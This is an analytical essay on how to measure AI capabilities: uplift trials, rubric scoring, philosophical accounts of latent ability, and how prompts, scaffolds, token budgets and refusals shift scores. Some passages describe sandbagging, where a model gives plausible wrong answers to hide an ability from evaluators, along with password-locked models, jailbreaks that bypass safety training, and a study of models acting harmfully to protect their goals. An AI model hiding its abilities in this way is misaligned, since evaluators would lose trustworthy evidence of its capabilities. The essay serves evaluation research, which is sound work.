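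In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark horizons he compares these with are 41 and 33 times longer, but they are extrapolated from METR's results using Epoch's index rather than measured directly. Part of the gap also arises because METR times newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist in the field. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

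Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as a week of an employee's work. They apply less directly to cyberattacks, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit works, much as METR's graders check task results.

### How an uplift trial works

A time horizon describes a model working alone. To measure how much a model helps a person, evaluators can run a controlled trial. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are concerned about, such as novices without laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and internet access, but only one gets the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better because its members were more skilled to begin with, and graders who don't know who used the model can't favour either group.

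Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 and described it in the model's 2025 system card, the testing report that a developer publishes with a model. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans against a rubric. People with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic treated this as one piece of evidence among several. It released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that they were necessary. OpenAI later took a similar precaution when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology.

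### The zero of a rubric

Suppose the group without the model averages 20 points out of 100 and the group with it averages 50, a multiple of 2.5. If whoever wrote the rubric then adds 20 points for elementary steps that everyone gets right, the averages become 40 and 70 and the multiple falls to 1.75, although nobody's plan has changed. Removing 10 points' worth of steps that everyone got right from the original rubric would instead raise the multiple to 4.

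| Rubric | Without the model | With the model | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 20 easy points added | 40 | 70 | 1.75 | 30 |
| 10 easy points removed | 10 | 40 | 4 | 30 |

A plan scores zero on such a rubric when it contains nothing the rubric's author chose to reward. The plan's writer may still have relevant knowledge, so the multiple has no fixed relation to how much the model helped. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at a twofold uplift would have to add them under the original rubric but not under the longer one.

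The ratio of points lost also depends on which steps the test includes. The groups lose 80 and 50 points. Adding steps that everyone passes doesn't change those numbers, but adding 20 points for steps that nobody passes raises them to 100 and 70. The difference stays at 30 points in both cases, but it measures progress towards a weapon only if the points represent equal amounts of progress. A plan could earn 90 points and still fail because of one missing step.

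The multiple can be used to rank models tested with the same rubric and control group, because it puts them in the same order as their scores. If people using a second model average 40 points on the original rubric, the two models' multiples are 2.5 and 2. Adding 20 easy points to the rubric lowers the multiples to 1.75 and 1.5, but the first model still ranks higher. Comparing multiples from different trials, or comparing a multiple with a threshold set for a different rubric, is much harder to justify.

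### Ratios of completion rates

Evaluators can avoid the rubric's arbitrary zero by counting how many people finish the task. A completion rate of zero means that nobody succeeded, and a group with a 10% rate succeeds twice as often as one with a 5% rate. The ratio also bears directly on danger, because evaluators can use it to predict how many times as many successes to expect from the same number of attempts by similar people.

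Uplift ratios are hard to interpret because few novices finish hard tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS describes. They registered their plans in advance and counted who completed a whole series of laboratory tasks. Of the 77 people with a model, 4 finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without one (6.6%). The ratio is 0.8, which, taken literally, would mean that the model made people slightly worse. If three more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.4.

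A standard approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped people complete the work, but it could not exclude a large benefit. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value, even if only a few people in the other group succeed.

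People with a model succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is steadier because it draws on many more successes. But it applies to single tasks, and the benefit could be larger or smaller for someone who needs all of them to work.

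The 2.5 from Anthropic's trial and the 0.8 from the laboratory don't refute each other, because the first is a ratio of rubric points for written plans and the second is a ratio of completion rates for physical work. It is quite possible that models from 2025 greatly improved novices' plans but did little to help them with the physical work. The laboratory result is better evidence about whether novices could carry out the work.

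Ratios of completion rates also depend on who takes part. If half of a skilled control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone with the model succeeds. If novices go from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4, but that is three more successes per hundred people, compared with up to fifty more in the skilled group. If a report gives both completion rates, readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

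### Uplift without a control group

Some claims about uplift concern a developer's own research, where a model that speeds up the creation of its successors could be dangerous. According to Naam, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Like Epoch's figure of 90% faster progress, this ratio depends on the assumption that each point on the index represents an equal increase in capability.

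Its weakness as a measure of uplift is that it has no control group. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and left open how much came from AI. Comparing one company before and after a date can't separate the two causes, since Anthropic's models improved while its budget grew. A trial that gave AI tools to randomly chosen research teams could separate them, at least for those teams' work.

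## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

Success rates, time horizons and uplift multiples describe what happened in a test, but a safety decision depends on what the model could do elsewhere, perhaps for someone with better prompts. Linguists and psychologists describe this difference with two terms from Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, competence for an underlying capacity and performance for how someone uses it on a particular occasion. A child who knows that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that knowledge because she misunderstands the question.

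Language models can similarly fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) mentions other causes of failure, including limits on computation and incidental demands of the task. A model that can find a software flaw might fail a hacking test because it runs out of tokens or formats its commands incorrectly.

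High scores can also mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another by relying on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion made up of words from the premises. Its scores fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. An account of ability therefore has to allow that a model can fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without it.

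### Reliable success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most AI researchers already use a simple definition. On this "orthodox" analysis, a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some conditions. The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. A program that picked every token at random could print a working exploit, but it would almost never do so. The phrase "some conditions" means that a model that fails with one prompt can still have the ability if it reliably succeeds with another.

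A model can reliably pass a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries because he has seen these particular vases before and memorised their labels. He could not sort new ones. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its right answers to them were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

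Prompts can produce the same problem. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the two numbers. If a prompting method wrote the right answer into every question, almost any model would answer reliably, and under the orthodox analysis it would then have almost any ability.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

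Their solution adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person has the ability to do something if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) traces this idea back at least to David Hume. To apply it to a language model, Harding and Sharadin first separate the model, meaning its weights and architecture, from its circumstances. The prompt wording, sampling method, scaffold and even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, count as background conditions. They accept that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations.

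Evaluators then turn the ability into a task, which consists of a range of queries and a rule for what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers and success means giving their sum. On the conditional analysis, the model can do the task if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the queries:

*If the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task.*

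Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do a task when its output is directed at that task, without assuming that models have intentions. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when evaluators alter the input in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same when they alter it in other ways.

Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it is adding the numbers, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34." A model told to say 57 fails the first test because it still says 57 when the numbers change. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because its answer can change when only the wording does.

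The full evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Choose how to turn the ability into a task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the model on every query under each set.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to decide which outputs were attempts at the task, and discard the rest.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

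Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, attempts 40 and succeeds on 38. Its ordinary score is 38%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. The second figure better indicates what an attacker could get by overcoming the refusals. Harding and Sharadin warn, however, that a judgment about the model's ability is only as reliable as the attempts it is based on. If the model had refused 98 requests and succeeded on the other two, its success rate would be 100%, but two attempts are too few to show much. The attempts may also be unrepresentative, for instance if the model tries only the easy requests. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may then have to examine the model's internal states.

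The analysis also separates two ways that better prompts raise a score. Including a few worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. A developer comparing two models should therefore look for the conditions that suit each one best, since a single shared prompt may handicap one model more than the other. The conditional excludes prompts that merely give the model the answer to repeat.

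The behavioural test does not work in every case. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so evaluators have few irrelevant changes to try. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way to apply their definition, and expect some cases to need evidence from inside the model.

### Models that refuse and models that aim to fail

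The analysis sensibly implies that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when a jailbreak gets it to attempt the task, however often it refuses in normal use. Safety training that rewards the answers people prefer makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks, but Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think it leaves the skills in place. The training makes relatively small changes to the weights, a little more fine-tuning undoes it, and jailbreaks bypass it.

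A model that refuses under every possible prompt is a harder case. Evaluators would discard all its outputs at step 4 and have nothing to assess at step 5. In logic, "if the model tries, it succeeds" can count as true merely because the model never tries. On that reading, a program that printed the same refusal in reply to everything would count as having any ability, including the ability to design a virus. Evaluators can avoid this absurd result by requiring a minimum number of attempts, but then they can't use the protocol to determine what a model that always refuses is able to do.

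Harding and Sharadin, who also discuss this case, think people would want to say that perfect safety training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They are unsure whether this last claim is definitely true or false, because their notion of trying is so thin. In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same problem about people. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if she chose to, but she cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say she can take one. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, have some of the same difficulties.

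One possible repair is Mandelkern and colleagues' 2017 proposal that a person can do something if there is an action practically available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do that thing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. A model that would almost never attempt an attack would then lack the ability to carry it out. That conclusion is reasonable if the public can reach the model only through prompts, but it would be dangerous if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

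Fine-tuning can provide evidence that a model has an ability it does not show. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned version as a different model, but say that its success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

The behavioural test can also miss sandbagging. A model might work out each sum correctly and then add one, answering 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34 however the question is worded. Its outputs would pass both parts of the test, so evaluators would count them as honest but wrong attempts and conclude that the model can't add. The underlying definition handles this case better, because "giving the sum plus one" explains the outputs better than "adding" does. But someone has to think of that explanation, which would be much harder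 if the model made plausible mistakes in a long piece of code.

A model that can add but deliberately gives random wrong answers would fail the second part of the test, and evaluators would discard its outputs. They would also discard the guesses of a model that can't add, so the test wouldn't show which model was hiding an ability. The definition still correctly distinguishes the two, because the sandbagging model would give the right answers under some other conditions. Researchers have built password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a set password. They use these models to study how well evaluators can bring out an ability without knowing the password.

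### Masks, finks and mimics

Philosophers have met similar problems with much simpler things than language models. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews several kinds of counterexample to the obvious analysis, which is that a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. Each kind has a counterpart in capability testing.

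| | Everyday object | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking | a filter blocks a working exploit before the user sees it |
| Fink | a device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it | fine-tuning during the test teaches the model the skill |
| Reverse fink | a device makes a live wire dead just before contact | fine-tuning meant to remove refusals damages the skill |
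| Mimic | someone who hates the sound of struck styrofoam tears up a sturdy dish | the prompt contains the answer |

Finks matter here because they are cases in which the test changes the thing being tested. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis describes a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came near it. In a finkish case, coming near might change his dispositions, the disc's, or both. His solution was to ask what the object would do if its inner nature stayed the same. Roughly, a wire is live if it has some internal property that, together with the touch of a conductor, would cause a current if the wire kept that property for long enough.

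For a language model, the weights are the natural property to hold fixed. Prompting doesn't change them, so a skill that appears in response to a prompt belongs to the original model, unless the prompt supplied it. Fine-tuning does change them, so attributing a skill shown afterwards to the original model requires further argument. Lewis's solution doesn't deal with masks, however, because a glass wrapped in packing material keeps its brittle structure and still doesn't break when struck.

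One way to handle masks is to distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve right now. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks the ability in that deployment. A company deciding whether to release the filtered product can assess the specific ability, as long as the filter works. If it is worried about theft of the model, it has to assess the general one.

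Refusals are harder to classify than filters because the obstacle is in the model's weights. Choi argues that an object can't block its own disposition in this way. On this view, a glass isn't fragile if it has an internal property that would remove its brittle structure as soon as something struck it. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about any system that would be its own fink. They argue that if part of the system always prevents the response, the whole system wouldn't respond, so it doesn't have the disposition. Several other philosophers disagree and think internal finks and masks are possible.

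Evaluators can largely avoid the dispute by stating what input the model is responding to. A model may be strongly disposed to write an exploit after a jailbreak but not at all disposed to write one when someone simply asks. Both claims can be tested, and an attacker only needs the jailbreak to work.

Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This handles rare masks and finks, and it allows one glass to be more fragile than another. But it is a poor guide to hidden dangers. A model that helps only when the prompt contains a particular password would help in a tiny proportion of cases, yet anyone who knew the password could get help every time. For misuse, it makes more sense to define capability by the best available method of eliciting it than by the average one.

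### A working definition

Let S(M, e) be the average score of model M under elicitation method e, which covers the prompt, tools, token budget, number of attempts and any further training. Let E be a stated set of methods and b a budget. The model's capability relative to E and b is its best score over the methods in E that cost no more than b:

C(M; E, b) = max { S(M, e) : e is in E and cost(e) ≤ b }.

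If evaluators have tested the model only under a method e₀, an ability to reach some score t is latent relative to E and b when

S(M, e₀) < t ≤ C(M; E, b).

The elicitation gap is C(M; E, b) − S(M, e₀). In the earlier example with ten hacking tasks, the model scored 20% without tools. If E adds only a command line, the model's capability is 50%, so it has no latent ability to score 60%. If E also allows five attempts per task, its capability is 80%, so the ability to score 60% is latent.

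Capability in this sense can only rise or stay the same as E or b grows. Every earlier method remains available, including the one that gave the best score, so the new maximum can't be lower. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) similarly treats what evaluators have observed as an inner region that grows with elicitation, and proposes that they report the gap between this region and an outer bound. The best score found so far is always a lower bound on capability, and an upper bound needs separate evidence.

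Observed scores are noisier than the averages in the definition. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on separate sets of 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The best of the 20 results will typically be about 63%, by luck. Running the best-scoring prompt again on fresh tasks corrects for this.

A larger budget, like a change of protocol, can reverse the ranking of two models, because one may gain more from it than the other. A fair comparison therefore uses the same E and b for both models, but the best prompt for each.

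Evaluators should choose E and b based on the threat. Someone using a chat window can vary the prompt, whereas a thief with the weights can also fine-tune the model and run it without filters. Evaluators also have to say whether the effort counted for a method includes the effort of finding it. A password takes almost no effort to type but may be impossible to guess, so the same model can have a high capability for an insider who knows it and a low one for everybody else.

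### Why the limits are necessary

If evaluators may use any method to elicit an ability, almost every model counts as having almost every ability. For example, if prompts may contain the answers, any model that can copy text will score 100%. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the method before they draw the tasks. A detailed hacking manual in the prompt is a less clear case, because it would help with new tasks too. If attackers have the manual, prompting with it belongs in E, the set of allowed methods, whether or not we say the model already had the skill.

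A definition of ability that allows unlimited training includes at least as much as one that allows unlimited prompting. Developers make capable models by training networks that start with random weights, so such a network can become good at hacking with enough training. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts with the old one's weights. If any amount of training were allowed, an untrained network of the right size would count as being as capable as Astra.

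Setting a budget removes the need for an exact line between revealing an ability and creating one. If an attacker with $1,000 can fine-tune a model into a useful assistant for cyberattacks, the danger is the same whether the fine-tuning exposed an old skill or taught a new one. The difference matters for other questions, such as whether somebody could get the same help through prompts alone. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. In the terms used here, their E excludes training.

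### Four ways for no method to reveal an ability

The statement "no method reveals this ability" can mean four different things. A latent ability is more plausible under some of these meanings than others, and under at least one it is impossible.

The weakest claim is that no method evaluators have tried reveals the ability. The model can still have it, and often quite likely does. The model with the ten hacking tasks was in this position before anyone gave it a command line. An honest report lists the methods tried, because "we found no dangerous capability" can describe an afternoon of prompting or months of work.

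A second possibility is that no method within the evaluators' resources reveals the ability. It may still be latent relative to larger resources, though not relative to theirs. This matters in practice because an evaluator with two weeks and a small team may be trying to rule out what a state could do with a year. The ability can also become easier to elicit after the test, for example if someone publishes a better scaffold.

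Third, a method might exist that no efficient search would find. Suppose a model shows a skill only after a password of 12 random letters and digits. There are about 3 × 10²¹ such passwords, so an evaluator who tried a million every second would need about 100 million years to try them all. The model still has the ability in a straightforward sense, because anyone who knows the password can use it. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some models can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test would detect. They don't show that ordinary training produces such models. An evaluator with access to the weights may also be able to bring out the skill without guessing the password.

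The strongest claim about an ability a model does not show is that no possible method would reveal it. If so, the ability isn't latent under the working definition, because no set of methods, on any budget, would produce the required score. But this claim is almost never true if "method" includes unlimited training, so it needs a restriction, such as "no prompt of any length reveals the ability, with the weights unchanged". An ability that no prompt reveals could still be latent relative to steering or fine-tuning.

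For capability testing, it seems right to say that a model has an ability only if something could bring it out. Barack and Jaegle defend this view of dispositions in general, replying to Martin, who held that some dispositions can never show themselves. They argue that a disposition always implies that some stimulus would produce the response. A model's weights might contain information that never affects an output, but if no prompt, training or intervention could put that information to use, it would be odd to call it an ability, and it could not help an attacker.

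### Where the ability lies

The working definition doesn't settle what an ability is. Realists hold that an ability lies in the model's weights and that tests provide evidence of it. *Representation in large language models* uses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as the "internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity", which fits the realist view. The best argument for realism is that something has to explain why the same skill appears under many different prompts, and why a method that takes little effort can bring it out in one model but not in another.

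Balasubramanian and colleagues have evidence of the kind realists need. They computed the average difference in internal activity between a small model with weak mathematical reasoning and a version of it with stronger reasoning. They then translated this difference into a larger model's internal format and added it to that model's activity while it answered questions. The larger model's score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, with no change to its weights. The version that its developer had trained further scored 67.8%.

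A shift in one direction at each layer probably carries far too little information to teach a model mathematics, so the larger model must already have had most of what it needed. The gains were also greater where the ability was stronger to begin with. This supports realism about mathematical reasoning in these models. Other skills may not have such a neat internal counterpart, and a model like BERT might get many of its successes from a collection of unrelated shortcuts.

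Operationalists treat abilities as they treat danger grades. For them, a claim that a model "can" do something is shorthand for its scores in stated conditions. This view is attractive because anyone can check such claims, whereas realists can always say that a model has an ability but nobody has found the right prompt. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took a similar approach to solubility in the 1930s. Under his rule, something put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, but the rule doesn't settle whether a sugar lump that is never put into water is soluble.

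Carnap accepted that consequence, but it is a serious problem for a strict operationalist about AI. Evaluators test a model under a few protocols to learn what will happen under others, including ones that attackers haven't invented yet. A strict operationalist won't go beyond the recorded scores, and so can't say anything about those other protocols. Operationalists can soften the view by including protocols that nobody has run, as the working definition does, but they then need some reason to expect one result rather than another. Facts about the weights are an obvious place to look for that reason.

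On the relative view, an ability belongs to a model together with its context. Barack and Jaegle illustrate this with a battery, a wire and a socket. Only the complete circuit is disposed to light a bulb. They argue that intelligence is similar, because the same agent performs very differently when its context changes. GPT-4 Turbo's jump in performance on buffer overflows with the Naptime scaffold fits this view well, because the higher score measures the model and the scaffold together.

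Barack and Jaegle's conclusion that different agents' intelligences are incommensurable goes further than their example requires. Evaluators can put two models in the same scaffold, or give each the best scaffold that a fixed budget allows, and compare the results. If one model succeeds and the other fails, the difference comes from the models, just as replacing a flat battery shows what the battery contributes to the circuit.

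For safety decisions, the relative view is the most useful of the three, as long as evaluators name the context. Others can test a claim like "This model can find unknown browser flaws with a command line and $1,000 of computing," and a company can compare it with a threat. Realism then becomes a hypothesis about why the claim is true and how far it extends to other methods. The context can also include a person. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it alone, in which case testing only the model would miss the danger.

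## How prompts, tools and token budgets change the score

Evaluators have to describe the context in which they measure what a model can do. They choose the wording of the prompt, any worked examples, the tools and scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. They also decide whether to tell the model when its answers are right, and how to handle refusals. Each choice can raise or lower the score, and several can change which of two models scores higher.

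### Prompts and worked examples

A badly worded prompt lowers a score if the model misunderstands the task. The layout of a question can also matter, because some models tend to choose answers in certain positions in a list. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work in which reordering multiple-choice options changed accuracy by between 13% and 75%. It also cites other research in which replacing the options with open-ended questions lowered scores by about 25 points on average. The lower score may be a better measure of knowledge, since a list of options can give clues to the answer.

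Evaluators can deal with this sensitivity by averaging over several wordings. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents each goal conflict to a model in ten ways, using five phrasings with two orders of the options for each. Averaging suits that study because it concerns how models tend to behave. In a capability test, evaluators instead want the best prompt they can find.

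Worked examples are solved sample tasks included in the prompt. They can raise a score by showing the model a method or the required format, but they don't help every model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models attempted 15 retail customer-service tasks under several scaffolds, one of which included worked examples. With that scaffold, Claude Sonnet tied its best result, but Claude Haiku had its second-worst. Sonnet led Haiku by three tasks with the examples and by one task under each of the other scaffolds. With only 15 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

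Examples can also inflate a score by leaking answers. The same paper relays a report that the benchmark's official examples for another task set, on airlines, overlap with its test questions.

### Tools and scaffolds

Access to a command line raises a model's score by letting it run its code and correct its mistakes. The scaffold, the software that runs the model during a test, determines what the model sees, how it learns of errors and when it must stop. *Frontier Lag* reports that METR found in 2024 that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

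That result comes from models that were surpassed long ago, but scaffolds still affect scores. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks, and the ranking of the models reversed between scaffolds. For four of the five models, the best scaffold also depended on the set of tasks. The fifth, Kimi, did best with the openJiuwen scaffold on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Kimi often writes tool commands in the wrong format, and the transcripts suggest that openJiuwen reports these errors in a way that helps Kimi recover. The GPT model did best with a much sparser scaffold.

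Rankings don't always change, however. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order under three scaffolds on 36 AI research tasks. Changing the scaffold moved each model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035, and Kimi's average over three runs moved by up to 0.055. The scaffold mainly affected how consistently a model did well. Reversals are probably more likely when models are close in ability, so evaluators who report a narrow lead have more reason to check it under a second scaffold.

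Stronger models may also depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o across scaffolds, but a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined. Yet Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points from a new scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, so stronger models may be just as dependent on the scaffold on harder tasks.

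Scaffolds also differ in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that, on one difficulty level of GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt under one scaffold and 6.4 under another. Two scaffolds that score similarly with a large token budget could therefore score very differently with a small one.

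### The token budget

When a model reaches its token limit, the run ends and usually counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution. A larger budget gives it more tokens to explore, test its work and recover from mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

The main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks using the same scaffold. It ran each task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told whether its answers were correct. The scaffold replaced older parts of a long run with the model's own summary, so the model could continue after filling its context window.

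The team also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, again with five runs per task, which brought the total to 12 models. One test has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and models could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

On the five main benchmarks, the gain from going beyond the usual published budget varied greatly:

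| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
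| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two gains of 0.3 points have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already so large that the study didn't quite double it. On HealthBench, the study multiplied the budget by about 600, and the models still barely improved. They may have lacked medical knowledge that further work couldn't supply, though McFadyen and colleagues say the scaffold or the automated grader could also be responsible.

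All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, though the study counted a rise of as little as 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget as improvement. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study done with the security firm Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In it, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

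On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps. Claude Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps.

Many attackers can afford such budgets. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Evaluators pay more because they have to run many tasks several times. At $10 a run, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost $3,550 per model.

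### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can get a higher score by solving new tasks, by using fewer tokens or by failing less often on tasks it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measure these improvements separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, a rule that excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve those tasks. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

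A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, each in half of its runs, has an average score of 30%. So does a model that always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the rest. The first model can solve twice as many tasks, but less reliably.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks the team analysed in this way. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model's estimated chance of reaching a task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was only 3.5 points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. Despite these average gains, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

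The study used one fairly simple scaffold, so a better one might have produced gains where this one didn't. Its FrontierMath results come from just 12 tasks, some of which may have been in newer models' training data. The team also didn't try more elaborate methods, so the results are better evidence of what longer runs can add than of the most a model can do.

### Attempts and feedback

Letting a model submit further answers during a run raised scores on all five main benchmarks, from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, most scores fell. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. As with any best-of-k score, counting any right answer is appropriate only for users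 who can recognise which answer is right.

Telling a model whether its answer is correct helps it decide whether to stop or try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The benefit of feedback was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks.

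Real users may not have such feedback, because someone has to know the answer to an expert-level question already to tell a model whether it is correct. Hackers can usually test an exploit, so it was reasonable to tell models when they had succeeded in the cybersecurity tests. However, an attack on a live target may give less feedback, and failed attempts may alert the defenders.

Evaluators can also divide a token budget among separate runs. With the same total budget, ten short runs solved 61% of the tasks on Humanity's Last Exam at least once, compared with 42% for a single long run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs solved 70% and one run solved 67%, but ten runs did better only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because with less than that each run was too short to get far enough. A best-of-ten score is ambiguous unless evaluators report whether each attempt had the full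 budget or a tenth of it.

### Refusals

The pattern of a model's refusals affects how much its score rises when evaluators remove them. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests at random and succeeds on half of the rest. It succeeds on 5% of single attempts, but on 64% of tasks if it gets 20 attempts at each. If it instead always refuses the same 90% of tasks, its score can't go above 10%, however many attempts it gets.

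Long tasks give a model more opportunities to refuse. A model with a 1% chance of refusing at each of 100 steps would get to the end only 37% of the time.

Evaluators also need a reliable way to identify refusals. Gringras used a language model to judge replies and found that a simpler keyword-based method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

### When score curves cross

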